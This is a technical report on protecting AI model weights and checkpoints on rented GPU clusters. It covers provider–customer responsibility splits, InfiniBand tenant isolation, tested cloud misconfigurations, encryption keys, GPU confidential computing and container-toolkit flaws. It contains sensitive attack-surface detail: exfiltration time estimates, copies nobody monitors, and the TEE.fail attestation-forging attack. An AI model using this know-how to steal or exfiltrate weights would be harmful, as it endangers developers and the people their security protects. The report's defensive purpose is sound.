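The description of NIST's overlay project says the overlays will address model weights, and one of the five planned overlays is for AI developers. So far NIST has released only a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive AI, in January 2026. The developer overlay could eventually give auditors a standard set of controls for weights, but the project does not yet assign security responsibilities to any party.

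The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI places its security commitments on the developer. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, commits signatories to protecting the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. A cloud company that only rents out the computers makes no commitment under the code, so the developer would have to obtain the provider's help through its contract.

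### A row for model weights

A matrix row for "model weights in a training cluster" would need more than the word "shared". It might contain the following entries, listed vertically for readability.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | Weights and checkpoints in GPU memory, on server disks and in shared storage |
| Control | Only approved people and programs can read or copy the weights |
| Assignee | Both |
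| Provider's part | Secure the layers it operates, keep other tenants out, limit and log its own staff's access, and erase disks before reuse |
| Customer's part | Decide which accounts and jobs may read the weights, encrypt stored checkpoints, delete old copies and limit outgoing traffic |
| Provider's evidence | Staff access logs, software and firmware versions for each server, and records of disk erasure |
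| Customer's evidence | Lists of permissions, logs of checkpoint reads, and tests of the limits on outgoing traffic |

The phrase "layers it operates" would need a list of those layers beneath it, because they vary by type of service. For managed Kubernetes, the row would also need to list who decides when to install a new node image.

No standard described here contains this whole row. The next table shows how close each one comes and how it treats firmware and the GPU network. "Named" means the standard mentions the item specifically. "Implied" means a general control or commitment appears to cover it.

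| Instrument | Model weights | BMC and DPU firmware | GPU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP matrix | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| FedRAMP configuration guide | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| PCI DSS | Outside its scope | Only if card data is at risk | Only if card data is at risk |
| ISO/IEC 27017 | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Cloud Controls Matrix | Implied | Implied | Implied |
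| AI Controls Matrix | Named | Implied | Implied |
| NIST AI overlays | Named, no assignee yet | Awaiting developer overlay | Awaiting developer overlay |
| EU code of practice | Named | Implied | Implied |

"Implied" coverage is often enough for ordinary data. A control that limits access to customer data applies to a file of model weights as much as to a payroll file. But a training run also holds weights in the memory of thousands of GPUs and keeps writing new copies until it ends. A provider could accurately answer a general question about stored data without mentioning the weights in memory or the new copies.

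Responsibility for firmware can be similarly unclear. FedRAMP's template for high-impact systems has controls for remote maintenance, signed components and vulnerability scanning that could all reasonably apply to a BMC. But the provider answers for the system as a whole, so it might describe how it scans its servers' operating systems without saying whether it also scans the BMC or the DPU. A developer should ask for a separate row for each, naming who installs updates and who can prove which version is running.

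For the GPU network, the general controls are mostly about separation. FedRAMP has a control for the physical or logical separation of information flows. ISO/IEC 27017 has a control for segregation in virtual computing environments, which IsecT describes as keeping tenants apart and protecting the provider's platform from them. A provider could satisfy both by keeping other tenants off the network, but that would not stop an intruder already inside the customer's cluster. The responsibility matrix therefore needs two rows for the network, one making the provider responsible for separating tenants and one making the customer responsible for limiting an intruder's movement between the customer's own servers.

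## Where a checkpoint travels, and where nobody clearly protects it

The matrix row for "model weights" covers many copies in many places. During training, the weights pass through GPU memory, server memory, a network and several kinds of storage, and the developer later copies them elsewhere to test and deploy the model. The provider and the customer have different powers in each place, so an arrangement that protects a stored file may not protect a copy in memory or on a broken disk.

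### How large a checkpoint is and how quickly it can leave

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) take up 2 terabytes (TB) at two bytes each. With Adam, a widely used optimiser, a checkpoint usually also stores a more precise four-byte copy of each weight and two four-byte running averages for it. These add 12 bytes per parameter, so the full checkpoint is about 14 TB.

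A thief who only wants to run the model needs just the 2 TB, which takes about 27 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second.

| Speed of the connection | Weights only (2 TB) | Full checkpoint (14 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 31 hours |
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| 100 Gbit/s | 2.7 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 400 Gbit/s | 40 seconds | 4.7 minutes |

These times assume that the thief has the whole connection. If the customer capped outgoing traffic at 100 megabits per second, sending out the weights would take about 44 hours. The thief could halve the times for the weights alone by rounding each weight to one byte, which usually lowers the model's quality slightly.

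Inside the cluster, a stolen copy of the weights is hard to spot by its size, because 2 TB is only a seventh of what the job writes at each checkpoint. In *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) assume, based on surveys by their research firm, SemiAnalysis, that customers rent between 2 and 25 TB of storage per GPU, so the copy would take up no more than one GPU's share. It should be easier to notice as it leaves the data centre, provided someone is measuring the traffic there.

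The table below covers the checkpoint from memory to disposal. "Administrators" means anyone with full rights on the server, including an intruder who has gained those rights.

| Stop | Who could read the weights | Who should protect them | Who could notice a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Administrators, or someone with physical access | Customer for its programs, provider for the hardware | Whoever monitors the server; probably nobody if the copying bypasses its software |
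| Host memory | Administrators, and the provider through any hypervisor | Whoever runs each software layer | Whoever monitors that layer |
| GPU network | The customer's servers, and other tenants if separation fails | Provider between tenants, customer within its cluster | Provider, in some cases |
| Local disk | Administrators, and anyone who obtains an unencrypted disk | Both | Whoever monitors the server |
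| Shared file system | Accounts with permission, and storage administrators | Both | Either side, if it logs reads |
| Object storage | Accounts with permission | Both | Customer, if it logs reads |
| Evaluation and deployment copies | Staff and administrators at each site | Customer and each site's provider | Customer, one site at a time |
| Deleted files | Anyone who can recover data from the disk | Customer deletes, provider erases | Probably nobody |
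| Failed disks | Anyone who handles them, if the data is readable | Provider | Provider, if it tracks each disk |

### In memory and between servers

The weights spend most of the run in GPU memory, split across many GPUs and normally unencrypted. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes three ways an attacker might reach them: controlling another server on the same infrastructure, controlling another tenant's GPU on the same high-speed connections, or attaching a device to the hardware. It cites earlier research in which an observer rebuilt a model exactly by recording the traffic between a server and its GPU. According to the paper, even confidential computing restricts access to GPU memory without encrypting its contents.

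Jain and colleagues, who study deployed models, consider weights less exposed during training because the values keep changing and the clusters are tightly managed. These reasons are only partly reassuring, because the values change little late in a run, so a copy made then is nearly as useful as the finished model. On a rented cluster, the provider also does much of that management.

NVIDIA recommends giving each server to a single tenant where possible, because sharing one between tenants' virtual machines is "inherently less secure". A developer that rents whole servers already has this protection, although its servers still share networks with other tenants.

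To save a checkpoint, the training program typically copies the weights from GPU memory to host memory (the server's ordinary memory) and then writes them to storage. Anyone with full administrator rights on the server's operating system can read them on the way. If the customer rents virtual machines, the provider's hypervisor can usually read them too, and the customer's security software would not detect it.

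Between checkpoints, the weights also cross the GPU network. In one common way of splitting a model, each GPU stores a slice of the weights and collects the other slices as it needs them. The network cards use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which Oracle says moves data straight into another server's host or GPU memory with little work for the CPU. Security software running on the CPU may therefore detect very little of the traffic.

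Some methods of recovering from hardware failures create further copies. Nanos, Shan and Cheang describe two:

- TorchFT, an open-source tool, divides the cluster into groups that each hold the whole model. When a group fails, a surviving one sends it the full model and optimiser state over HTTP, an ordinary web protocol with no encryption of its own. In the example, that is a transfer of about 14 TB.
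- AWS's "checkpointless" training on HyperPod keeps spare copies of each GPU's slice on other GPUs. One complete spare copy takes up roughly as much memory as a checkpoint, so again about 14 TB.

These copies never pass through the storage system, so a developer that relies on storage logs to track its weights would miss them.

### On disk and in storage

The four data disks in one of NVIDIA's server trays hold about 15 TB in total, just enough for the full checkpoint, and any one of them could hold the 2 TB of weights. In practice, each server often saves only its own slice of the checkpoint. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, part of its requirements for AI clouds, calls for self-encrypting drives. These drives can protect the data on a disk that someone removes from the server, but they decrypt data for any program with permission to read it, so they don't stop an intruder who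 has logged in.

The provider and the customer are both responsible for securing the shared file system. The provider keeps tenants' volumes apart, and the customer decides which of its users can open which files. A program running under a researcher's account can usually read everything the researcher can. File systems do not always log each read, and without those logs neither side could later tell whether a checkpoint was stolen or loaded for a normal restart.

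Object storage, which holds files as separate items that programs request over a network, gives the customer more security controls. CoreWeave checks each request against access policies that the customer writes. Google Cloud encrypts stored objects by default and offers a security perimeter intended to stop data from leaving even when an attacker has valid credentials. Copying a checkpoint is probably easiest to notice in object storage, but only if the customer logs access to its checkpoints and somebody reviews the logs.

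After training, the developer can drop the optimiser's state and copy the 2 TB of weights to other clusters for evaluation and deployment. Those clusters may belong to other providers, each with its own division of responsibilities. Jain and colleagues point out that deployed weights stay unchanged in GPU memory for long periods, so an attacker can target them repeatedly. Only the developer can keep a full list of the copies. Google Cloud suggests using software to inventory the models in a Kubernetes cluster, but this wouldn't find a copy that someone had already taken elsewhere.

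### Deletion and failed disks

After the customer deletes a checkpoint, its data can remain on the disk until something overwrites it. The customer often cannot access the physical disks behind a shared storage service, so it depends on the provider to erase them.

NVIDIA requires providers to clear data between tenants and when they replace hardware. Clearing data drives between tenants includes cryptographic erasure, which makes the stored data unreadable by destroying its encryption key. Providers must also wipe GPU memory and reset the security chip and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. The requirement doesn't mention giving the departing customer proof that its data was cleared.

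Disks also leave during a rental. According to Nanos, Shan and Cheang, experienced providers keep 2 to 6% of their servers as spares to replace failed ones quickly. The failed server then goes for repair, possibly with part of the weights still on its disks. A drive that no longer responds can't carry out an erase command. If the drive was encrypted and its key is inaccessible, the risk is small. Otherwise someone has to destroy the drive, and the customer is unlikely to be there to see it.

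### How the GPU network separates tenants

Many GPU clusters connect their servers with a type of network called InfiniBand. NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* describes the network's central software, the subnet manager, which finds every device, gives each an address and decides which devices may communicate. On a cluster with several tenants, the provider runs the subnet manager.

The subnet manager assigns each server's network card to one or more partitions. Every data packet carries a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the other shows whether the sender is a full or limited member of it. Full members can communicate with every member of the partition, but limited members can't communicate with each other. The receiving card and the switches beside the servers can check the key and discard packets that don't match.

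Every device also belongs to a default partition, because the subnet manager has to reach them all. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* tell operators to make tenants' servers limited members of it, so they can exchange messages with the subnet manager but not with other tenants' servers. If the operator makes them full members by mistake, the default partition connects servers that the other partitions were meant to keep apart.

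Management keys protect the settings. The subnet manager stores a key in each device, and the device rejects changes from anyone without it. A separate key protects sensitive requests to the subnet administrator, the service that provides information about what is on the network. Operators have to enable several of these protections in configuration files.

None of these keys encrypts the traffic. NVIDIA says in its security guide that they act as access tokens and take no part in cryptographic operations. But in a later post about one-click security settings, it says that tenants are "cryptographically and logically separated". The guide's description better matches how the keys work, so customers shouldn't take the post as a promise of encryption. NVIDIA's requirements for AI clouds include encrypting all traffic between servers, which partition keys can't do.

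Oracle's account of its own InfiniBand clusters shows how much more a careful provider may have to do. Oracle says InfiniBand was designed for shared supercomputers whose users were not trying to attack each other. On bare metal, a tenant has full administrator rights and can change the identifier that determines which partition its network card joins. Oracle therefore records the identifiers at the factory and gives the subnet manager a map of every connection. The subnet manager disables the port of any card with the wrong identifier. Oracle also gives each device its own management key and replaces the keys daily, whereas it says most operators use one key for the whole network. Oracle's description does not include any outside test of these measures.

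The customer can't configure any of this, since a server that could choose its own partition could join another tenant's. Checking it is also difficult. The customer can run standard diagnostic tools from its own servers, and if they list another company's machines, something is wrong. If they don't, the customer still doesn't know whether the management keys are in place or whether the settings will be the same next week. NVIDIA's software can now produce a security score and a list of errors, but it runs in the operator's console, so a customer could reasonably ask its provider for the results.

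Alerts have a similar limit. Oracle's switches report packets that they drop for having the wrong partition key. If the operator mistakenly puts two tenants in the same partition, their keys match and the switches let the packets through without raising an alert.

### What SemiAnalysis found on rented clusters

The best public evidence of how often providers get this wrong comes from SemiAnalysis, which rates GPU clouds under the name ClusterMAX. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports extensive tests of 32 clusters from 25 providers, mostly between April and July 2026. "Neoclouds" are companies that specialise in renting out GPUs.

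The providers supplied the clusters, and the testers had the same access as an ordinary customer. They compared installed software with the minimum safe versions, checked the configuration and looked for other tenants' systems. They also interviewed customers and providers about design choices that a customer can't see from inside a cluster. They looked only for publicly known weaknesses, some more than three years old. They reported each one they found to the provider, then either confirmed the repair themselves or got written confirmation of it.

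Across the tests, Nanos and colleagues could see information about other tenants in several ways:

- Some providers had left the network for the servers' BMCs open to tenants.
- Some ordinary networks had no separate segment for each tenant.
- Some InfiniBand networks had missing or wrongly configured keys.
- Some storage servers did not properly enforce permissions on volumes, and some storage set-ups let customers reach the provider's underlying network.
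- Some monitoring dashboards showed other customers' data.

On one InfiniBand network, the provider had created a separate partition for the testers but left the default partition open to them. A standard query returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, and the names revealed other customers. The testers stopped there and told the provider to fix both the partition and the key for the subnet administrator. This may be the earlier test of visible endpoints that the article says finished in November 2025. After that test, the provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase the finding.

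On another network, the testers could list 80 servers but could not get their own four to communicate properly. Those four were full members of the default partition, and the provider had set no management key. The provider said this happened because it had rushed to hand over the cluster before finishing its preparation. It also confirmed that its own login key worked on every server in the cluster.

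The list of hostnames shows that the provider's separation had failed, and it would help an attacker choose a target, but it does not contain anyone's weights. Reading another server's memory over RDMA requires other keys, and the testers did not report reading memory this way on either network.

The most serious finding came from a provider whose tenants shared a Kubernetes control plane. Old software and missing network rules let the testers run commands on the servers of a second tenant, which the provider had set up for the test. An attacker with that access could probably have read any checkpoint the servers could open. The testers also found that the provider moved machines between tenants without reinstalling them, which seems to conflict with NVIDIA's rules on clearing data.

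The results don't show how common each fault is. Providers chose which clusters to hand over for testing, and they may prepare such clusters better than usual. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) sent out the criteria for the previous round, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, in advance, and some providers patched critical flaws before handing over a cluster. The unfinished network with 80 visible servers suggests that test clusters can also be less well prepared than usual.

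SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest, since it sells research on data centres and GPU prices and its ratings draw attention to that work. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, state that client payments have no connection to the ratings. Most providers in the security findings are unnamed, so outsiders can't check the claims or read the providers' side. Still, the commands and partition numbers are specific, and the faults match mistakes NVIDIA warns against in its guidelines. NVIDIA also says that InfiniBand's isolation features "remain underutilized". The findings are good evidence that such failures happen on commercial clusters, though they apply less directly to a frontier developer with a cluster to itself.

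### The gaps, by cause

Some of the gaps exist because the providers' documents assign the task to nobody in particular:

- Recovery copies on other GPUs, or in transit between them. The customer is responsible for these only because they count as its data.
- The container runtime, which several providers' lists leave out.
- Drives that fail too badly for anyone to erase. The provider handles the hardware, but NVIDIA's requirement doesn't say who must destroy such a drive or confirm its destruction.

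In other cases, the responsible party can't do the work:

- The customer is responsible for its weights in GPU memory but can't secure the building or inspect the hardware for a device that records traffic. More than 20 experts whom Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted ranked a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth in importance among the field's priorities, and confidential computing fourth. Some of the authors work for companies that could profit from other recommendations in the paper.
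- The customer is responsible for deleting old checkpoints but can't erase the provider's shared disks.

The remaining tasks have a capable owner, but the customer can't readily check the work:

- The provider sets the partitions and management keys on the GPU network. The customer may be able to find a fault but can't confirm that there are none.
- The provider keeps tenants' storage volumes apart, and the customer sees only its own.
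- The provider clears disks and GPU memory after the customer leaves, when the customer no longer has access to the servers.
- The provider removes failed disks during a run, and the customer may never learn which ones held part of a checkpoint.

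## Encryption keys, operator access and confidential computing

A customer can't watch its provider erase disks or keep tenants apart, but encryption can limit the harm if the provider makes a mistake in either task. How much it helps depends on who holds the key and whether the provider's staff can reach the weights while they are unencrypted in memory during training.

### Who holds the keys

Cloud storage commonly uses two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the checkpoint, and a second key, held in a separate key-management service, encrypts the data key. When a training job loads the checkpoint, the storage service uses the key service to decrypt the data key, then decrypts the checkpoint with it. Whoever controls the second key therefore controls who can read the checkpoint.

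By default, the cloud provider holds both the encrypted data and the keys that decrypt it. Google Cloud, for example, automatically encrypts stored files, and the customer cannot control when Google's systems use the keys.

Google's customers can instead manage the second key inside Google's key service. They can decide which accounts may use it, log each use and disable it. Google calls these "keys that you control". Customers do control the permissions, but Google still runs the machines that store the keys.

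A customer can also keep the second key outside the provider, in its own system or another company's. The provider's storage service then needs that system to unlock each data key. If the outside system fails, the training job may be unable to load a checkpoint. The storage service still briefly handles the unlocked data key. To avoid this, the customer has to encrypt the checkpoint before uploading it.

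The table shows what each arrangement leaves within reach.

| Holder of the second key | Rogue operator at the provider | Stolen customer credential | Legal order to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Stored checkpoints, if internal controls fail | Every checkpoint the account can read | Stored checkpoints, decrypted |
| Customer, in the provider's key service | Stored checkpoints, if the operator can defeat the key service | The same, if the account may also use the key | Decrypted checkpoints, if the provider is able to use the key |
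| Customer, outside the provider | Encrypted files, plus anything decrypted for use | The same, unless the outside system refuses the request | Encrypted files, and possibly data in use |

Moving the key does little to protect against stolen credentials. A training job needs permission to decrypt its own checkpoints, and a thief with the job's credentials has the same permission. The customer can disable the key once it notices the theft, but this doesn't protect copies the thief has already decrypted.

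Moving the key helps more against a legal order, though the provider's design also matters. AWS says its key service is one of several that protect customer content from "inadvertent or even coerced disclosure", because staff run them through automation and restricted interfaces. If that is right, AWS could not hand over a key even if a court ordered it to. A government might instead order a provider to change its software, if the country's law allows that. A court could also order the AI developer to hand over its checkpoints, which the developer can decrypt wherever the key is kept.

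### AWS Nitro and operator access

None of these arrangements protects the weights in memory, where they must be decrypted for the job to run. Their security there depends on whether the provider's staff can get into the machine.

AWS builds its cloud servers on the Nitro System, its own combination of hardware and software, launched in 2017. An administrator can log in to an ordinary host server to repair it, and could read customers' data while doing so. AWS claims that its employees have no way to log in to a Nitro host.

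In late 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review this claim (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). NCC reported that "as a matter of design" it found no gaps that would compromise AWS's claims. It also found no indication that an employee could obtain this kind of access, according to an AWS post reproduced in Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*.

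The review is better evidence than AWS's word alone, because NCC examined a design that customers can't inspect. But AWS paid for it, and NCC focused on specific claims AWS had made. The review is also more than three years old and predates NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Like AWS's audit reports, it can't show the state of a particular host.

Even if the claim is accurate, there are still several ways to reach the weights. An intruder with the customer's credentials can log in to the customer's virtual machine, and Nitro will treat the login as legitimate. AWS also writes and installs the Nitro software, so the customer has to trust that nobody adds harmful code to an update. People who follow AI security disagree about whether a provider's executives could bypass such designs with physical access to the servers.

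The claim that NCC reviewed in 2023 also covers only the hosts, while a checkpoint is in storage much of the time. AWS has since made the same claim about other services, including its managed Kubernetes service, which NCC reviewed separately. AWS's list of examples, which it presents as partial, does not include its object storage or SageMaker HyperPod. A developer that trains on HyperPod should ask whether the claim extends to HyperPod's control plane.

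### How confidential computing works on a GPU

With Nitro, the customer relies on AWS to have built a machine that its own operators cannot get into. Confidential computing relies instead on the chip makers, whose hardware is meant to keep the operator out even if the operator controls the hypervisor. The hardware also gives the customer signed evidence that the protection is on.

The protection starts with the server's main processor. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Both run the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the hypervisor never has. NVIDIA's GPUs can then join that protected machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe roughly this sequence:

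1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and restarts it.
2. The GPU loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
3. The GPU driver, inside the confidential virtual machine, agrees on a secret session key with the GPU's firmware.
4. The customer checks a signed report on the GPU, a step called attestation.
5. If the check succeeds, the customer's programs can run on the GPU.
6. At the end, the system clears the GPU before the virtual machine shuts down, and the keys disappear.

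The link between the processor and the GPU needs protection against devices that record its traffic, and the GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly. The driver therefore encrypts data with the session key and places it in shared memory called a bounce buffer, from which the GPU copies and decrypts it. Each message uses a fresh starting value, so two identical messages look different to an eavesdropper. The receiver uses a tag attached to each message to detect tampering, and it rejects old messages that are resent.

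Confidential mode also stops the BMC from accessing the customer's data on the GPU and lets it read only basic health information. This matters on a rented server because the provider usually controls the BMC.

Jain and colleagues describe GPU memory as unencrypted, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists memory encryption as an improvement in the Blackwell generation. Nertney and Mandakolathur don't resolve the conflict, because they mention keys that encrypt GPU memory but also describe the GPU decrypting data as it arrives in the protected area. Either way, the protection should stop the provider's software from reading the weights. Whether the memory is encrypted matters if an attacker can probe the chip itself, which is much harder than attaching a device to a cable or slot.

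For attestation, each GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings with a private key that NVIDIA fuses into it at the factory. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a verification service that compares this report, and measurements from the main processor, with known good values. The customer's key system sends the storage key that decrypts the model only after this check succeeds.

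The developer could therefore encrypt its training checkpoints with a key held outside the cloud and release the key only to machines that pass the check. A provider's employee who copied a checkpoint or started an altered virtual machine would not get the key.

### Which GPUs support it, and what it costs

NVIDIA has gradually extended confidential computing to larger groups of GPUs.

| Generation | GPUs in one protected machine | Traffic between those GPUs |
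|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | One, or eight in a mode called Protected PCIe | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Up to eight | Encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72, a full rack | Encrypted |

Blackwell's encryption between GPUs was not ready at first. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user who couldn't get it working learned that a later driver would add it, and afterwards confirmed that it worked on eight GPUs. NVIDIA (2026) announced at the end of May that production of the newer Rubin platform was ramping up, and VentureBeat describes Rubin as the first platform to extend the protection across a whole rack.

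NVIDIA also sold full racks of 72 GPUs in the Blackwell generation. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing vendor, lists a "Confidential Bare Metal" mode for these racks, in which the tenant has to build and harden the host operating system. Super Protocol's page has inconsistent dates, so a developer should confirm this with NVIDIA.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the best measurements of how much confidential computing slows training. Asad and Grunseid trained models on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with confidential computing on and then off, and changed nothing else. With it on, a training step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95 (13% longer) for a model with 41 billion parameters, and 11% longer for a second model built from many specialised sub-networks. The slowdown rose to 24% when they trained the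 first model with less precise numbers to save time, because encrypted traffic then made up more of each step.

Almost all of the extra time came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, while the calculations were as fast as before. The slowdown was smaller when running a finished model, at about 1 to 3% with well-configured software, though it was 30 to 40% with some standard configurations. NVIDIA's own tests on B300s found performance losses of 1 to 7.5% when running a model. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the slowdown looks small, but they published their settings and their unfavourable results.

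An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found much larger slowdowns when training models on four protected GPUs, each holding a complete copy of the model. Training steps took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, an old and fairly small language model. The GPUs exchanged many small messages and had to encrypt and check each one. Grouping them into larger messages reduced the slowdown to about three times. The two studies used different models and ways of dividing the work, so they aren't directly comparable, but Blackwell's dedicated encryption hardware may explain part of the difference.

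A 10 to 13% penalty would add roughly $8 million to $10 million to the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4. A developer might accept that to protect its most valuable files. But the estimate assumes that the penalty stays the same across thousands of GPUs, which a test on one server can't establish.

The network between servers is the most likely problem. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network card. Data has to pass through the main processor at each end, over the encrypted bounce buffers. These moved about 10 gigabytes per second at best in their tests, while a 400 Gbit/s network card can carry 50 gigabytes per second. A newer standard called TDISP could remove this detour by bringing the network card inside the protected machine, but the server they tested did not yet support it.

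Most uses of confidential computing that providers describe are smaller than a frontier training run. Google Cloud promotes its confidential G4 machines for running and fine-tuning models, among other uses, and hosts part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which answers users' requests. Neither shows that the technology works for a training run on thousands of GPUs. A developer that had completed such a run might have reasons not to announce it.

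### Authorised users and physical attacks

Confidential computing protects the customer's software from the provider, but not from intruders who get in as the customer. Google Cloud says that its confidential nodes, the protected servers in its managed Kubernetes service, don't stop "application-level exploits or authorized users who have node-level access". If a thief steals the login of an engineer with command-line access to the training servers, the hardware will decrypt the weights for the thief as it does for the engineer. Google therefore recommends strict limits on command-line access and debugging, and the customer has to set them.

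Someone with physical access may be able to defeat the hardware's protections. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. The attacker places a small device between a server's memory module and its slot, and records the encrypted data passing between them. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the equipment costs less than $1,000, and the attack affects every Intel processor with TDX.

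The attack works because the memory encryption on these processors is deterministic, so identical data produces identical encrypted data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this as a trade-off made to encrypt terabytes of memory. An attacker can use the resulting patterns to recover secret keys, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports, the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). With those keys, an attacker can forge a report for a machine that has no protection, and NVIDIA's GPU attestation fails too because it relies on the main processor. A developer that trusted the forged report would send its decryption key to the attacker.

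The attacker also has to take control of the operating system's kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). That is a serious obstacle for an intruder, but less of one for a rogue employee of the provider, who may already control the host's software and have a reason to be in the building. Confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from such employees.

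SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media wrote that neither intends to issue mitigations. Both companies have long treated physical attacks as out of scope for these products. NVIDIA's position before the attack was less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against devices on the memory connection as a goal, but put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. A $1,000 device on a memory slot could reasonably fall under either description.

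If the attestation reports identify individual machines, the customer can reduce the risk by releasing its encryption keys only to machines it knows it has rented. This would stop an attacker from using a key taken from a server elsewhere. It would not help if the attacker tampered with one of the customer's own servers, so the locks, guards and cameras at the data centre still matter.

### The customer's job of checking attestations

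Attestation gives the customer a new security task. A signed report is useful only if somebody compares it with the expected values and withholds the key when they don't match. A customer that turns on confidential computing but sends the key without checking the report has encrypted memory, but no evidence of which software is reading it.

Checking attestations on a large cluster is continuous work. Every driver or firmware update changes the values the customer should expect, and the customer has to decide how long to accept the old ones. Servers also fail, and the customer has to check each replacement before it joins the run. If a replacement fails the check, someone has to choose between delaying an expensive run and sending the weights to a machine that may be unsafe. Jain and colleagues point out that a single unprotected server is enough to expose the weights. In a survey cited by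 VentureBeat, 84% of respondents reported difficulty validating attestations and 75% reported a shortage of skills.

Customers can have another company do the comparison, but then they have to trust that company. NVIDIA runs a verification service for its GPUs. Google Cloud runs one for its confidential machines. Google's service checks the evidence partly against "Google's internal security policies" and signs the result. The signature proves that Google approved the machine, so a developer worried about Google's own staff would want to do its own check of the underlying evidence.

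The report also covers only the software and firmware that the chip makers chose to measure, which may leave out other firmware in the server. NVIDIA says the check typically happens once, at startup, so it won't reveal an intruder who breaks into the customer's training program later.

Confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters, which engineers use to tune software, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. NVIDIA's development mode turns them back on. A training team that tunes its software constantly may be tempted to leave that mode on, so the customer should also check the attestation reports for it.

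### Google's claim for GKE Hypercluster

Google makes its strongest claim about operator access for GKE Hypercluster, a version of its managed Kubernetes service for very large AI jobs. Google Cloud's conference session description, *GKE hypercluster*, says that Google designed the service with Anthropic and that it can manage more than a million AI chips as one pool. A component called the Titanium Intelligence Enclave supposedly makes model weights "cryptographically invisible to cloud providers and platform admins alike".

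According to the security guidance introduced in July in *Securing AI at Enterprise Scale* (Messenger and Kularathna, 2026), Hypercluster provides "cryptographic attestation" that even Google Cloud can't inspect a tenant's data. This promises evidence as well as secrecy, so it goes further than AWS's claim that Nitro hosts have no login.

Google's ordinary confidential nodes don't protect against authorised users with access to the node. If "platform admins" includes the customer's own administrators and Hypercluster keeps them out, a thief with an administrator's login would no longer automatically get the weights. But the training code still has to read the weights, so a thief who could alter the approved code, or get a malicious version approved, might still copy them out.

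Neither description explains how the enclave works, which chips it covers or whether it resists physical attacks. It's also unclear how much of the claim applies to training. Google Cloud's *GKE supercluster*, a version of the session description with a different product name, describes a session on how to "secure and train" demanding models at scale, but the *GKE hypercluster* version doesn't mention training. According to Endigest, which publishes machine-written summaries of company blogs, Hypercluster is in "private GA", which presumably means only selected customers can use it.

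An attestation can prove that a machine is running a particular piece of software, but showing that the software has no way to leak data requires inspecting the code. Google also designs the Titan security chips that its hardware protection depends on, so a customer checking Google's claim would be relying on Google for part of the proof.

Anthropic helped design and build Hypercluster, which suggests that at least one frontier developer wanted this protection, but also means that its involvement isn't independent confirmation that the protection works. A developer considering Hypercluster should ask for an outside review like the one AWS commissioned for Nitro, and for the code and expected measurements needed to check the attestations without Google's help.

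## Who patches GPU drivers and container runtimes, and when

Confidential computing does little to stop an intruder who has administrator rights on the customer's own servers, and intruders can gain those rights by exploiting outdated software. On a GPU server, the GPU driver and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit need particular attention. The toolkit works with the container runtime to make the GPUs available inside containers.

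Containers are supposed to keep programs away from the server's own files and settings, but the NVIDIA Container Toolkit has to cross that boundary. NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* explains that the driver and toolkit need high privileges on Kubernetes clusters because they have to access the server's files and hardware, restart system services and load code into the operating system's kernel. A flaw in the toolkit can give a malicious container the same privileges, which would let it access the model weights.

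### Three flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

CVE-2024-0132, a publicly known flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. The toolkit checked whether a container could access part of the server's file system, and an attacker could interfere between the check and the access. A rogue user or program could then escape its container and ultimately take complete control of the server, according to *Security Advisory 2024-104* (2024) from CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity team. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in September 2024 with version 1.16.2 of the toolkit.

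That fix was incomplete, SecurityWeek reported, citing an analysis by the security company Trend Micro. Another security company, Wiz, had pointed out a way around it in February 2025, now tracked as CVE-2025-23359. NVIDIA fixed this in version 1.17.4, but The Hacker News (2025) reported that this version is still vulnerable if the operator turns on one optional feature. A customer that promptly installed the first fix could reasonably have thought for about five months that the problem was solved.

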